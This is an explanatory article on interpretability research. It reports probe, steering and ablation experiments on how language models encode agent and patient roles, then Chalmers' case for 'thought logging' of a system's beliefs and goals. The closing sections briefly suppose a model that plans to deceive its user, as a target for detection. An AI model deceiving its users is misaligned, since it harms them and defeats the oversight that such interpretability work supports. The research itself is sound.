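The vector at the end of the sentence contains the role, but almost all of that information is outside the workspace. Probes recover the role from the workspace no better than from a random part of the vector of the same size, and more flexible probes didn't change this. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the words most active in the workspace included "noun", "pronoun" and "Passive", which describe the sentence's grammar but don't show who did what.

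Denning and colleagues, by contrast, found little sign of roles in vectors at the end of a sentence. The two studies used different models and gave their probes different tasks. Dawlah's probe had to identify one person's role in one sentence, while Denning's had to compare two sentences and succeed on structures that weren't in its training data.

### Would the probe recognise a new agent?

When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on two pairs of people and tested it on the third, its accuracy at the end of the sentence fell from nearly 0.99 to 0.283 for the full residual stream. A probe that had learned only about particular people should get about half the answers right on a new pair, but this one got most of them wrong, as if the labels were reversed. The researchers attribute this to the design of the test, because the reversal occurred whichever part of the vector the probe read.

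At the token for the person in question, probes of the full residual stream did transfer to new pairs, with accuracies between 0.594 and 0.644, while probes of the workspace scored between 0.510 and 0.524. For active and passive sentences, even a perfect probe would average only 0.75 at this token, because it can do no better than chance when the person comes first. For example, "The doctor treated" and "The doctor was treated" are identical up to and including "doctor", so the model's vector at that word must be the same in both.

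But these figures are hard to rely on. In Qwen, a random part of the vector transferred better than the whole vector, with an accuracy of 0.713 against 0.594. This may be because a probe with more numbers to work with picks up more facts about the people in its training data.

The near-perfect scores within pairs therefore show that the models distinguish "the doctor treated the nurse" from "the nurse treated the doctor", but not that they have a general agent role that doctors, teachers and drivers can all fill. A model might instead have a separate code for each person in each role. McCoy and colleagues tested this possibility by leaving out combinations of fillers and roles.

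### Pushing and deleting

To test whether the models use roles in the workspace, Dawlah and colleagues tried to change those roles. For each person, they estimated a direction that should make the model treat that person as the agent, then added it to or subtracted it from the vector.

A push might work by making the model more likely to output "doctor", whoever did the treating. To rule this out, the researchers compared sentences in which the doctor is the agent with sentences in which the doctor is the patient. They measured the model's preference for "doctor" over "lawyer" as the log ratio of the two words' probabilities. In the example above, this averages 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. If a push adds 1 to both averages, the gap stays the same, but if it changes which noun the model represents as the agent, it should mostly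 affect the sentences in which the doctor is the patient, so the gap should shrink.

In Gemma-3-12B, pushes in opposite directions moved the preference by 0.94 and −0.99, and a random push hardly moved it. But in all three models, the pushes affected the gap no more than pushes meant for someone who wasn't in the sentence, such as a chef. Dawlah and colleagues conclude that these directions affect what the model reports about roles but not how it assigns them. A simpler interpretation is that the directions promote a word. The method that produced the effect chose each direction for its ability to raise the score of one person's name over the other's.

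There are two reasons to be cautious about the failure to change roles. First, the researchers accept that their edits may have been too weak to affect the roles. When they tested the strength of their method by trying to turn "doctor" into "nurse" in the workspace, the probability of the other word should have changed by at least 0.05, but the largest change in any model was 0.0048. Second, their formulas calculate each direction from the full residual stream without restricting it to the workspace, so it isn't clear how far the result applies to the workspace.

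Deleting parts of the workspace had a larger effect. The researchers removed the ten most active workspace directions at the person's token and asked the model who did what. They also asked which person matched a clue about a profession, to check whether the deletion had damaged the model's memory of the people in general. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on roles fell from 99 to 74 per cent, while accuracy on professions remained at 92 per cent. Deleting ten random directions did almost no damage specific to roles, and deleting workspace directions at the end of the sentence did none.

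Dawlah and colleagues found no such damage in Qwen and report a positive result for only one of the three models. The result for Gemma-3-12B is less clear than that count suggests. Its accuracy on roles fell from 88 to 74 per cent, and the measure of role-specific damage was 0.273, almost the same as the 0.275 for the larger Gemma. The researchers don't count this result because the two kinds of question were not equally hard for this model to begin with, and accuracy on professions fell as well.

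Deleting the workspace damages answers about roles even though a probe can hardly find roles there. This could be because the model needs the workspace for something else, such as tracking the person to whom it will later assign a role. When the doctor comes first in an active or passive sentence, the vector at "doctor" can't yet contain the role, so any damage in those sentences must come from losing something other than the role.

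The role information outside the workspace, by contrast, is easy to decode, but none of these experiments swapped it and checked whether the answers changed. The models must use some record of roles, since they usually answer correctly, but it may not be the one the probe reads at the end of the sentence. Dawlah and colleagues suggest replacing a vector with one from the same sentence with the roles reversed, which would be a more direct test.

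### From concepts to beliefs and goals

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that researchers should try to identify a system's propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude combines a proposition, such as "it will rain today", with an attitude to it, such as believing it, wanting it or thinking it 25 per cent likely.

A list of active concepts leaves out both parts. If "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Adding "don't" to the list would distinguish these, but no added word would distinguish the two sentences about deception. Even a complete proposition isn't enough, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one whose goal is for a war to break out.

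Chalmers proposes "thought logging", which would keep a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the resulting goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, and so on without end. The log would therefore have to include only the active or most important attitudes.

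According to Chalmers, most theories of mental content appeal to information, use or both. A state represents cats under an information principle if it reliably occurs when cats are around, and under a use principle if it leads to behaviour directed at cats. Probes provide evidence about information and interventions about use, so the difference between a role that can be decoded and one that the model uses matters to philosophers as well as engineers.

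Chalmers finds a different obstacle in each of the current methods:

- Probes need examples for which researchers already know the truth, and each standard probe looks for one proposition, so it won't reveal a plan that nobody has thought of. Probes also tend to detect something like belief, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals.
- Sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation vector down into a few active features out of millions, can reveal concepts that nobody was looking for. But there are far too many propositions for each to have its own feature.
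- Researchers have edited a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises tourists accordingly. Given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model still doesn't answer "the Eiffel Tower".
- A model's written reasoning already consists of sentences, so its roles are explicit, but it may misdescribe the computation or leave out important steps.

The Eiffel Tower case is relevant to argument structure because the edit seems to have changed a one-way association from the tower to a city, rather than a fact the model can use in either direction. If the model used a single record of what is where to answer questions about both the tower and the city, an edit to that record should affect both sets of answers.

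Chalmers says researchers can use a broad notion of belief and desire, on which even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target, in response to the objection that AI systems have no minds and so no beliefs or desires. He also says that a system can have propositional attitudes without a language of thought. It could therefore be correct to say that a model plans to deceive the user even if no part of the model corresponds to the deceiver's role. Dawlah's experiments concern the internal record of such roles, so failing to find one in the workspace wouldn't by itself show that the model has no such plan.

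Chalmers considers work by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt a promising step from concepts to propositions. Their method uses one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to determine which name goes with which country. Pairing "Greg" with "Italy" is enough to show that Greg lives in Italy. To show that the model plans to deceive the user, the method would have to identify the deceiver as well as pair "model" with "user".
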